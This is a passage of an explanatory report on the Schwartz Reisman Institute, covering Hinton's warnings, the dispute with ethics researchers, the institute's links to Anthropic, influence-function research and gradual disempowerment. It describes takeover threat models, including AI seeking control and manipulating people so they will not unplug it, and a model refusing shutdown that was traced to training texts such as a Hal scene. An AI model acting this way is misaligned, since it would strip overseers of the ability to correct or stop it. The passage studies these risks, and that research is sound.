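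The register suits catastrophic risk better than it suits harms like discrimination. A bank's lending model can discriminate against thousands of people and still be far too small to require registration. Lowering the threshold to include it would bring in a huge number of ordinary programs. Even then, a confidential file on how the bank trained its model would not give a rejected borrower the explanation and the means of appeal they need.

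California's bill moved between the two concerns. The 2025 version required applicants to plan for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control. The June 2026 version gave priority to standards for systems that state law already covered, and the committee's background discussion described audits that had found racial bias in criminal justice software and in Twitter's photo-cropping tool. Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, but not discrimination.

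A government that adopted the whole regulatory market would probably still license different firms for different harms. A red-teaming company would need biologists and people who can break a model's safeguards, while a firm regulating hiring would need employment lawyers and statisticians. The two would hold the same kind of licence but have few reasons to work together. Cooperation would matter more in the office that licensed them both, where officials would have to split a limited budget between checking for a common harm and checking for a catastrophe that may never happen.

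## Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and his place at the institute

In May 2023 an American television interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton about researchers who had warned of harm from AI before he did. Hinton replied that their concerns were less serious than the danger of AI taking over, and ethics researchers objected publicly. By then he had joined SRI's advisory board. He is now the institute's strategic advisor and its most famous member, so what he says about these two kinds of harm affects how outsiders see SRI.

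Hinton is a computer scientist and cognitive psychologist who came to Toronto in 1987. He spent decades studying neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Google bought his start-up in 2013, and for the next ten years he divided his time between the company and the university. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work that made modern AI possible.

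### From Google to Convocation Hall

The *New York Times* reported on May 1, 2023 that Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. According to Fortune (2023), he called Google a "proper steward" of the technology but worried that fake text and images would leave ordinary people unable to tell what was true.

He gave more personal reasons in other interviews that week, many of which appear in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*. He was 75, forgot things when he programmed, and thought it was time to retire. He had also long assumed that the brain learned better than any computer model, but systems like GPT-4 had persuaded him that the models might have the better way of learning. He had once thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He now predicted 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence".

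Hinton had not signed the March letter that asked laboratories to pause for six months. He thought stopping might be quite sensible but expecting it was naive, because Chinese researchers would carry on if American ones stopped. Fortune quoted him calling a pause "utterly unrealistic". He wanted a large research effort instead, and said several times that he had no solution.

At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton's name came first on the list of signatories. Malay Mail (2023) reported that more than 350 AI executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, joined experts and professors in signing it. It called for no specific action, so people who disagreed about a pause could all sign.

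On October 27, 2023, Hinton gave a lecture called "Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?" at the University of Toronto's Convocation Hall. SRI and the computer science department hosted it with the Vector Institute and the university's Cosmic Future Initiative as collaborators. The 1,730-seat hall was fully booked. Sheila McIlraith, who is still an associate director of SRI, ran the long question session that followed, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* (2023). She had told the University of Toronto Department of Computer Science beforehand that the conversation about AI needed to be multidisciplinary, and the questions came from philosophers and students of cognition as well as computer scientists.

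Two days before the lecture, SRI's weekly seminar hosted Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent sceptic who often criticises exaggerated claims about AI. Hinton, by contrast, expected AI to take over. The two spoke at separate events and shared only a venue.

### How copies of a model pool what they learn

Most of the lecture was about computation. According to the timestamps in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?*, Hinton spent about 41 minutes on how machines compute and whether they understand language, then seven and a half minutes on whether people could control a superintelligence.

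Hinton's argument, summarised in the abstract on the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Visionary Thinkers* page, starts with a difference between computers and brains. A digital computer keeps its software separate from its hardware. This takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but any number of machines can run exactly the same model, and the model survives when one of them breaks. Hinton calls such a model immortal. Engineers could instead build computers that work more like brains, using little power and exploiting the quirks of their own circuits. Whatever such a computer learned would be useless on any other machine and would be lost when that computer broke.

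A neural network holds what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of one model and gives each copy different text to learn from. Each copy calculates a change to every weight, and then all the copies apply the average of those changes. With two copies, if one calculates an increase of 0.04 for a certain weight and the other calculates a decrease of 0.02, both raise it by 0.01. The copies stay identical, and each learns something from the text given to the other.

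People cannot share knowledge by copying connection weights, because no two brains have the same connections and a weight from one would be useless in another. Someone who has learned quantum mechanics has to explain it in sentences, and the listener has to struggle until they can produce similar answers. Hinton calls this process slow and painful.

He has also put numbers on the difference. A model with a trillion connections exchanges about a trillion bits each time its copies share their changes, he says in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. A listener's notes on another of his lectures, under the title *Hinton*, give about 100 bits for a human sentence. One exchange between copies would then carry as much as

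10¹² bits ÷ 10² bits per sentence = 10¹⁰ sentences

or ten billion sentences. A person who spoke one sentence every five seconds, day and night, would need almost 1,600 years to say them all.

Hinton said in 2026 that future systems would be "billions of times better" than people at sharing information, but the figure in his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* is "millions of times". The comparison is rough because it counts raw bits. Many of the proposed changes to the weights are tiny or repeat one another, whereas a driver can learn a great deal from a short sentence such as "the bridge is closed" because of what the driver already knows. But even if only one bit in a thousand were useful, a single exchange would still match ten million sentences, so a large error in the figures would not change his conclusion.

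A more important limit is that copies normally share these changes only during training, on data the company has chosen. A chatbot's weights usually don't change while it talks to customers. Sharing explains how a model can come to know far more than any one person, but it doesn't mean that every copy in use instantly learns what the others hear.

In a second comparison in May 2023, Hinton estimated that large language models had about a trillion connections and a human brain about 100 trillion, yet GPT-4 probably knew a thousand times as much as a person. On those figures, each connection in the model holds 100,000 times as much knowledge as one in the brain. He took this as a sign that backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight contributed to an error, may be a much better way to learn than the brain's own method. This comparison seems weaker than the one about sharing,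 since much of the brain handles seeing, moving and running the body, and nobody has a good way to count what a person knows.

### Why a system might seek control

A system could know far more than people and still be harmless, so the argument also depends on a claim about goals. Evolution gave people goals they cannot switch off, such as avoiding pain and getting enough to eat. AI systems did not evolve and have no such goals unless somebody builds them in. Hinton suggests in his abstract that they should be less prone than people to religion and war.

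A useful system has to set itself smaller goals to reach a larger one. An agent that books a trip, for example, has to get access to a calendar and a credit card. Hinton told an interviewer in May that a capable system would quickly realise that getting more control is a good sub-goal, because it helps with nearly everything else.

Hinton expected a superintelligence to gain control mostly through people, having learned manipulation from every novel and from Machiavelli. He compared its victims to a two-year-old who is asked to choose between peas and cauliflower and doesn't realise he could refuse both. A system this persuasive would not need to operate any machinery itself. Hinton concluded in his abstract that people probably could not stop a superintelligence that wanted control, so the most urgent research question is how to ensure that none ever wants it.

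The step from sub-goals to control is the weakest part of the argument. An agent that books a trip gains nothing from controlling more than one credit card. The worry makes most sense for systems with open-ended goals, and in his Bristol abstract Hinton singles out developing AI to maximise short-term profits as incredibly risky.

Hinton was vague about how likely these dangers were. In March 2023 he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity "somewhere between 1% and 100%". In October he told the audience at Convocation Hall, "My guess is that they will take over," and added that he hoped he was wrong.

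### Objections and replies

Jennifer Nagel, a philosopher and one of SRI's first research leads, asked in the question session whether the best AI systems might take people's side because they found people interesting. She said she could be a good conversation partner for Hinton without being smarter than him, as long as she knew something he didn't. Hinton had given a bleaker view in May, when he said AI might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, and after that maybe not. Nagel's suggestion gives a superintelligence a reason to preserve some people, but not to let them decide anything.

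Shalev Lifshitz, an undergraduate in McIlraith's research group, argued with Hinton about whether chatbots understand what they are doing. Hinton says they do. One of his examples from May was a puzzle he had given GPT-4. He told it that the rooms in his house were white, blue or yellow and that yellow paint would fade to white within a year, then asked what he should do if he wanted all the rooms to be white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to paint the blue rooms yellow. Lifshitz remained undecided, because he thought it depended on what "understanding" means.

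Hinton's warning doesn't really depend on winning this argument, because a system that reliably finds effective steps towards a goal could do harm whether or not philosophers agree that it understands them. The warning also doesn't depend on his claim that chatbots may have subjective experience. *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (Kalvapalle, 2025) reports that the question of subjective experience came up again when he spoke in the same hall in 2025.

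Other critics wrote to Hinton on Twitter. In May 2023 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos said that most AI researchers thought the idea of AI ending civilisation was baloney. Hinton replied that most people had once thought the earth was flat, and asked how Domingos planned to stop a much smarter system from manipulating people. The first point shows only that majorities can be wrong, but the question is a better reply because a critic who accepts that such systems are possible would need to answer it. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and human thinking, suggested asking cognitive scientists when machines would become smarter than people. Hinton answered, "I am a cognitive scientist," which is true but doesn't show what others in the field think.

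Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging service Signal, told Fast Company in *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* that there was no evidence of consciousness in these models and that people could still unplug the servers. Hinton's argument about manipulation addresses the second point, because a persuasive enough system would talk people out of unplugging it. His argument holds for the future systems he had in mind, but it did not describe the chatbots of 2023 well.

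In 2016 Hinton predicted that radiologists would stop reading scans within five years. In a later interview, summarised by CEOInterviews, he acknowledged the mistake and said he had not fully understood what radiologists do. He also said he had become slightly more optimistic about designing AI that cares about people. His mistake about radiologists suggests treating his estimate of 5 to 20 years for superintelligence as loosely as he did, though it doesn't show that superintelligence is far away.

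### The dispute with ethics researchers

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, lost her job there in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. On May 2, 2023, Jake Tapper of CNN asked Hinton whether he wished he had stood behind her and other whistleblowers. Hinton answered that their concerns were "rather different" from his. He said they "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of AI systems "getting more intelligent than us and taking over" (CNN, 2023). He also said it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company.

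Critics had two complaints, the first about his conduct. Fortune reported that Margaret Mitchell, who had led AI ethics work at Google, was upset that Hinton had not spoken up during his ten years in a powerful position there, especially when Gebru was forced out. Whittaker had organised Google employees against a contract to build image recognition for military drones. She says Google pushed her out in 2019, while the company says she chose to leave. She told Fast Company that she had not seen Hinton at any of the rallies, and called his interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour". In her view, a senior person who stays silent when colleagues lose their jobs helps create a workplace that punishes people for raising concerns.

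This complaint seems fair. Hinton was famous enough to speak up with little risk, and his remark about leaving first doesn't much help people who cannot afford to leave. Whittaker said employees have more power when they stay and refuse together to do the work. But none of this is evidence about whether AI could escape human control.

The second complaint was about the ranking. Whittaker found it "stunning" that anyone would say that present harms were not existential, when they fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and workers with insecure jobs. She and Hinton were partly using the word in different senses, since he meant a threat to humanity as a whole and she meant a threat to individual people. For example, a person who wrongly loses disability benefits may lose their home or even their life.

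Hinton and Whittaker also disagreed about power. Hinton told CNN that "we're all in the same boat" if AI takes over, so China and the United States might agree on that danger even if they agreed on nothing else. He thought technology companies were most likely to find a way to keep AI under control. Whittaker thought a handful of companies controlling AI was the main problem, and that talk of a takeover drew attention away from it. She told the Thomson Reuters Foundation, in an interview that Malay Mail carried, that meaningful regulation would come from the people most at risk of harm, and she favoured privacy law and labour organising. Someone who shares her view but also takes the risk of extinction seriously still has good reason to distrust a safety plan that relies on the companies' engineers.

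Hinton named three kinds of harm in the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026). The first is misuse, such as cybercrime, corrupted elections and autonomous weapons. The second is massive job loss, which he said large companies were not thinking about, and the third is AI itself taking over. The first two can happen without superintelligence. He now also wants an informed public to put pressure on politicians, and in November 2025 he appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss jobs and inequality. This puts him somewhat closer to Whittaker's politics than his earlier confidence in the companies did.

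Still, the list leaves out most of what ethics researchers at SRI study, including discrimination, privacy and decisions that nobody has to explain. Hinton had already talked about manipulated elections and robot soldiers in 2023, so including misuse was not a concession.

### The paper in *Science*

Three days before his lecture, Hinton and 23 co-authors released *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which sets out what companies and governments should do about AI systems that act on their own. The paper is a better test of whether Hinton worked with the institute's researchers than anything he said on television. *Science* published the final version in May 2024, with 25 authors. Hadfield, McIlraith and Tegan Maharaj, another Toronto researcher, all listed SRI as an affiliation. Hinton listed the university and the Vector Institute.

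The authors estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. They ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also want governments to set up expert agencies with far more money. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* compares the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget at the time, $10 million, with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion.

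Under the proposal, developers of the most powerful models would have to show that their systems are safe. They would do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within certain limits. For example, a developer that claims its model could not copy itself to outside servers would have to identify the ways the model might do so and show what prevents each one. The government would set the limits and employ experts to check the argument. Outside auditors could examine the model's internal workings and retrain it to look for hidden abilities.

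Some rules would take effect automatically when AI reached a certain level of capability, and relax if progress slowed. Legislators who disagree about how fast AI will advance could then vote for the same law. Governments should be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems.

The paper cites Hadfield's work on incomplete contracts for the point that rewards usually fail to capture what designers intend, and her work on regulatory markets as one of its sources on reducing risk. It also calls for developers to register key information about frontier systems, as she had proposed that July.

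Bengio and colleagues cover present harms more briefly. They say that misinformation and discrimination by algorithms are already evident, and warn that more advanced AI could increase injustice, inequality and surveillance. One of their research priorities is to reduce bias and include the values of the many populations that AI will affect. They write that dealing with present or future harm is "not a question of either/or", because the two often have similar causes and solutions. Hinton put his name to the paper less than six months after he had ranked one kind of harm above the other on CNN.

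The paper offers little support for that claim. It cites a magazine article that one of its authors co-wrote and a policy document from the Center for AI Safety, but it doesn't work through a case in which one measure reduces both kinds of harm. Some of its measures probably would reduce both. Auditors with full access to a model could check it for racial bias while looking for dangerous abilities, and stricter liability would help victims of either kind of harm. But the paper recommends the closest scrutiny for the few most powerful systems and light treatment for small, predictable models, so most lending software would avoid close oversight, as it would under Hadfield's register. The paper also doesn't divide the proposed third of research budgets between safety and ethical use, so a company could meet the target without spending anything on research into discrimination.

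The authors did cite work from the other community, including a policy brief from the AI Now Institute, a report that Margaret Mitchell co-wrote, and *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks's book on how automated systems treat poor Americans. At least one of the SRI authors, Maharaj, had already worked between the two communities, as the last-named author of a 2023 paper at the main academic conference on fairness and accountability about harms from increasingly independent algorithms.

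The paper's 25 authors include lawyers, a historian and a psychologist as well as computer scientists, but the paper only partly combines research on AI risk with research on AI ethics. Its question came from the risk side, few of its authors are known mainly for research on present harm, and it cites ethics research largely in the footnotes. The paper is weak evidence about SRI itself. Oxford named two authors as press contacts, Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, and both had positions at Oxford, which suggests that the paper was organised there.

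### Hinton's posts at SRI and the Good Ventures gift

The Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) recruited Hinton to its first advisory board as a leading computer scientist, before he began campaigning about the dangers of AI. The institute's undated announcement of the board describes him as a vice-president at Google. It probably dates from late 2021 or very early 2022, because it lists another member, James Manyika, at McKinsey, which he left for Google in early 2022. Hinton was also on the board for 2024–26.

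Hinton has since become strategic advisor, and the institute now lists him first on its leadership page, above the director. The page doesn't include the date he took the role, but it mentions honours he received in 2025, so its current text dates from that year or later.

In January 2026 the university announced a gift of US$700,000 to support Hinton's work through SRI. It came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The money pays for Hinton's advocacy as what the university calls a global ambassador for AI safety, and lets him choose the events and conversations where he thinks he can do the most good. The university describes SRI as the "home base" for this work.

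The gift is worth a little under C$1 million, which would pay for nearly 130 of SRI's one-year graduate fellowships at the current rate. It does not fund any new research at SRI, but it may still be a sensible use of the money for a donor who wants governments to act, because Hinton, unlike a graduate student, can reach millions of people through programmes such as *60 Minutes*.

Besides visibility, SRI may gain students. When asked at the 2023 lecture what young researchers should do, Hinton said, "Work on AI safety," and mentioned Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, who took up their SRI chairs the following year. A student who took his advice could find a supervisor in the same building. Funders and politicians who would not otherwise have heard of SRI may also listen to it. Grosse said in the announcement that Hinton's long work on human cognition makes it harder for sceptics to dismiss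 the risks as speculation. These benefits are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

Two initiatives named after Hinton are based outside SRI. The University of Toronto's *U of T establishes new Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence* describes a professorship in the computer science department, with $20 million in funding split equally between Google and the university. The AI Safety Foundation, a separate organisation with Hinton, Grosse and Duvenaud on its board, presents the Hinton Lectures, an annual public series, according to WhatsYourTech's *AI Risks and Rewards in the Hinton Lecture Spotlight* (2024).

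So far, Hinton's presence has done more for SRI's risk researchers than for its ethics researchers. The gift announcement describes only his own work and that of McIlraith and Grosse, both computer scientists. McIlraith is trying to make AI systems consider how their decisions affect other people's welfare and freedom to act, and Grosse traces unexpected behaviour back to the training data that caused it. But one of Hinton's three harms would suit a joint project well. SRI would need its social scientists as much as its computer scientists to find out who would lose work to AI agents, and whether those people could still influence how companies use the agents. Such a study would cost far less than US$700,000, and Hinton could get it a large audience.

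## The AI safety chairs, the Vector Institute and gradual disempowerment

Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, the researchers Hinton had mentioned to students, became Schwartz Reisman Chairs in the summer of 2024, with terms running to 2029. Lie began a four-year term as director at the same time. He told the University of Toronto, in *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*, that he wanted SRI and the university to be "the primary places in Canada – and perhaps in the world" for AI safety.

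Grosse said he wanted to understand and reduce catastrophic risks. Duvenaud hoped that SRI would become a "centre of gravity" where computer scientists met lawyers, economists and officials, so that governments would have credible people to consult when making decisions about AI. Both men were also working at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### Professors with jobs at Anthropic

Duvenaud has since finished what the Schwartz Reisman Institute calls an extended sabbatical on Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Grosse still works on the company's alignment team, where he studies how training data shape a model's behaviour, which is also one of his main subjects at the university.

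The best argument for such posts is the access they give researchers. University researchers can download open models, but they can't normally see a company's training data or its customers' conversations. For *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues worked with researchers at Anthropic on models with up to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The largest model previously studied with this kind of method had 300 million.

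A more recent example from Duvenaud's work is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations between Claude and its users. Duvenaud wrote it with Sharma and McCain, who were then at Anthropic, and one other author. Outside researchers could not have done the study without the company's help. The four looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgments and personal decisions to the model. They used a tool that groups and summarises conversations so that researchers don't have to read people's private messages.

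The case against dual posts is that Grosse studies the dangers of a technology his employer sells. If he found a serious fault in a Claude model a week before its release, as a professor he would want to publish it, but Anthropic might prefer him to wait. A less obvious problem is that a researcher who will need the company's models again next year has a reason to choose questions the company likes.

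Both the university and SRI name Anthropic, so readers can take the connection into account. The university's announcement describes no further safeguards, such as a rule on whether the company can block a paper or whether a chair must stay out of decisions that affect the company. Universities usually have general rules about outside work, but the public can't learn from them how Toronto handles a professor who studies his own employer's product.

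The published research is somewhat reassuring because it includes results that don't flatter Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more approval than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs or choices. They also found that a model trained to judge whether answers are helpful, honest and harmless sometimes scored the more harmful answer higher. But readers see only published papers, so they can't tell whether anyone dropped or softened others.

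### Shared people, shared rooms and shared research

All five academics in SRI's leadership are also connected to the Vector Institute. Grosse and Duvenaud are founding members, McIlraith holds a research chair there, Lie is a faculty affiliate, and Hinton gave Vector as an affiliation on the *Science* paper. Some SRI affiliates also have Vector connections, including the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot, who holds posts at both institutes and in the law faculty, according to the University of Toronto's *CIFAR Talks AI Safety*.

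The two institutes have also shared a building since 2024, when the Schwartz Reisman Innovation Campus opened. Duvenaud gave a lecture there on testing models for dangerous capabilities, according to the University of Toronto's *The Big Picture of LLM Dangerous Capability Evals*. Members of both institutes also meet through the Toronto AI Safety Discussion Group, which predates the building. Its monthly meetings can help students find supervisors and help people find others working on the same problem, but they don't commit anyone to a shared project.

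The two institutes also share some research. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) improved on Grosse's method for tracing behaviour to training data. Five of the six authors listed Vector, including Grosse and McIlraith, the only two who also listed SRI. The paper therefore counts as the work of both institutes. It is joint research between two members of SRI's leadership, but both are computer scientists who work on AI safety.

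The Canadian AI Safety Institute draws on the same group of researchers. The federal government launched it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and the research organisation CIFAR runs the institute's programme for outside researchers. Papernot co-directs that programme with Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal. McIlraith sits on the institute's research council. Lie and Duvenaud belong to an advisory group on safe and secure AI at the federal department responsible for the institute.

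A country of Canada's size has few AI safety specialists, so some overlap between advisers and researchers is hard to avoid. This overlap gives Toronto researchers an unusually good chance of shaping which safety questions Canada funds. Papernot and Régis could use the programme to fund work on risk and ethics together, since Papernot knows how models fail and Régis knows the law.

### Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data

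When a chatbot begs a user not to shut it down, it may be repeating text from its training data or pursuing a goal of its own, and the difference matters a great deal for safety. Grosse looks for evidence in the training data using influence functions, a statistical method that estimates how a model would change if its developers added one more piece of text to that data.

The simplest case is a model with a single parameter, θ, which learns to predict a number from the examples 2, 4 and 6. If the penalty for each example z is ½(z − θ)², the best choice is the average, θ = 4. Now add the example 10. The influence function estimates the change in θ as

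−(1/N) × (slope of the new example's penalty) ÷ (curvature of the average penalty)

where N is the number of original examples. The slope shows how strongly the new example pulls on θ, and the curvature shows how strongly the old examples resist. Here the slope is −6, the curvature is 1 and N is 3, so the formula predicts that θ will rise by 2, to 6. Retraining would actually give 5.5. With 300 original examples instead of three, the formula would predict a rise of 0.02 and the true rise would be 0.0199. The estimate is very good when each example is a tiny part of the whole.

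In a language model, the slope is a list with one entry per parameter, and the curvature is a table with an entry for every pair of parameters. For 52 billion parameters, the table would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. Researchers usually avoided storing it by approaching the answer through thousands of small corrections, each of which took at least as much computation as a normal training step.

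Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between the network's layers. Within each layer, it replaces the large table with two small ones, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the training signals at its output. It then remeasures the curvature in each direction that the small tables pick out. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full table would have a trillion entries, while EK-FAC needs about three million. The researchers found it about as accurate as the older method and much faster.

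They tried it on a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it enjoys "living and learning". For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts only shared words with the conversation, such as "continue" and "existing". One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential text was a science fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. Another influential text described a man close to death in a desert.

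Grosse and colleagues concluded that such behaviour came mostly from imitating examples in the training data, not from sophisticated planning. This is only partly reassuring, because imitating Hal is harmless in a chat window but might not be when the model controls a company's servers. The evidence was also indirect, because the assistant that refused to shut down had received extra training, while the influence calculations used models without it.

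Influence was usually spread over many texts, so a developer couldn't remove the behaviour by deleting one novel. Word order also mattered more than the researchers expected. For example, when a model has to complete the sentence "The capital of Ruritania is", a training text that names Ruritania before its capital can have a strong influence, while one that names the capital first has almost none, even though both contain the same fact.

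The method still has serious problems. For a large network, it estimates how the trained model would shift if it had to fit one more text while staying close to its present behaviour, rather than what full retraining would do. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed approximation errors, incomplete training and the basic idea itself, since a change in a model's parameters doesn't reliably correspond to a change in its behaviour.

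Wang and colleagues fixed part of the approximation error by starting from EK-FAC's answer and improving it with a few hundred further steps. They then retrained models on different parts of the data and checked whether the method ranked the results correctly. A perfect ranking would score 1, and the method scored around 0.5 in many tests. For one type of image network, EK-FAC scored 0.25, while averaging the new method over several models raised the score to 0.6. The new method is clearly better, but still too unreliable to prove that a particular text caused a particular answer.

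Checking the method on large models takes a lot of computing. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, the retraining took about 5,700 hours on graphics chips, equivalent to nearly eight months on a single chip. Heimersheim, Tucker and colleagues note in *Concept Influence* (2026) that a search based on one example can favour texts with similar wording over texts with similar meaning. They use concepts represented inside the model instead. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues still call the whole question "a fundamental open problem" in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026).

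A reliable version of the method would be useful to both of SRI's research communities. Researchers could use the same calculation to study why a model writes weaker references for women or why it resists shutdown. Wang and colleagues mention making systems fairer as one application, although their experiments concern the method's accuracy.

### A society that no longer needs people

Duvenaud's best-known work as chair is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could lose control of their societies even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. A peer-reviewed version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), later appeared at a major machine learning conference.

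"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the fact that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well today. Voting and consumer choice are part of the reason, but the paper argues that a larger part is that these systems can't run without people. The argument resembles Hadfield's account of contracts because in both, people rely on protections that nobody has written down.

About 60% of American economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and can pay for it because an employer wants the customer's work. None of these people has to care about the customer. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, the customer loses both a wage and most of their influence over what companies produce.

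Companies would find it hard to hold back, because a firm that waits for managers to approve every decision could lose business to one that lets AI decide. Young people might also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would speed up the change. Kulveit and colleagues think people could remain fairly rich while losing their influence, or could end up struggling to afford land and energy that AI businesses also want.

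Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. AI systems can now write stories, recommend them and learn from them, so an idea might spread because it suits machines. The paper's example is Sydney, an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Journalists and users wrote about it, their articles became training data, and later models from other companies could easily imitate it. Nobody had planned for Sydney to spread, though it did little damage.

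States need taxes, soldiers and officials. Imagine a country that raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from wages and what workers buy with them. If bad schools and clinics reduce people's work by a tenth, the treasury loses $8 billion, so even a finance minister who cares only about revenue has a reason to improve them. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. The government now raises $200 billion, but only $4 billion comes from workers. The same decline in work would cost it $0.4 billion, or 0.2% of its income, which might be less than it would lose from a power cut at the data centres.

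This country could still hold elections, and the minister might still care about schools, but a general strike would no longer frighten her much. If machines also did most police and military work, there would be fewer officers to refuse an unjust order. The authors compare this to states that live on oil income and can ignore their citizens.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose interest in their citizens. It wrongly claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Saudi citizens live comfortably but have very little say in how the country is run, which is closer to what Kulveit and his co-authors describe. Norway is a better reason for hope. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, though its government has always needed people to staff the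 police and the army.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that a failing system could weaken a healthy one instead of being corrected by it. If the state supports everyone whose job has disappeared, people come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. If voters demand limits on automation, companies can spend their AI profits on lobbying against those limits and on advertising that changes voters' minds. Each loss of influence makes the next one harder to prevent, until people can't recover what they have lost. The paper classes that outcome as an existential catastrophe, which could end in extinction if people could no longer secure basic necessities.

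### Whether people could keep their influence

Being needed has often failed to protect people. American plantations depended on enslaved workers and treated them terribly. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies look after them, partly because they vote. Labour gives people power mainly when they can refuse to work, and some people without jobs have other sources of power. Kulveit and colleagues admit that societies have done abhorrent things and don't claim that present institutions are just. They could also reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and that no country has supported nearly its whole population this way.

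A more familiar objection is that new technology has always created new jobs. The reply is that earlier machines replaced particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people the more complex work around them, which AI might also do. This reply is good if AI becomes better than people at nearly everything, but much weaker if people keep an advantage in a large share of jobs.

People might also use AI to defend themselves. If everyone had a loyal and very capable assistant, the assistants could explain new laws, expose lobbying and help millions of people negotiate together. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among their proposals, but they still think aligning individual systems isn't enough, because companies would have loyal AI too. The outcome would depend partly on who could afford the better systems.

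*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for companies run by AI agents, responds to the objection that such companies would hasten disempowerment. It argues that the profits from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment are political. That seems right, but Kulveit and his co-authors describe how politics may be weakening at the same time. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a sympathetic review, thezvi knew of no good solution.

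The claim that the loss would be permanent is the hardest to support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes depending on AI from being disempowered by it. Under its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A city that lets AI run its buses depends on AI, but it can still hire drivers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems.

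*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, and points out that they combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a slow loss of human power. The combination is open to doubt because AI depends on chip factories, power grids and international trade, and a society in serious disorder might well stop improving AI. But disempowerment doesn't have to involve disorder, and an economy could grow quickly while most people's influence shrank.

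The proposals in "Gradual Disempowerment" are less developed than its diagnosis. The paper calls for governments to measure AI's share of the economy and the share of large corporate decisions that AI makes. Governments could also tax AI income and require human oversight of critical decisions, but countries that did so might fall behind others that didn't. The paper therefore treats such limits mostly as temporary measures. It calls for research on how to align whole institutions, and says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment.

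The study of Claude conversations provides a little evidence about individuals. Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but a service with ten million conversations a day could still have thousands of these daily. Some people asked the model to write dozens of messages to a romantic partner and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later expressed regret, using words like "it wasn't me".

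These users had lost some control over a decision, which is quite different from a population losing control of its government. The paper connects the two by suggesting that teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone before AI replaces anyone completely. If the teams win but their work reflects their members' values poorly, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still doing it. It doesn't test whether this is happening.

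### The Post-AGI workshops

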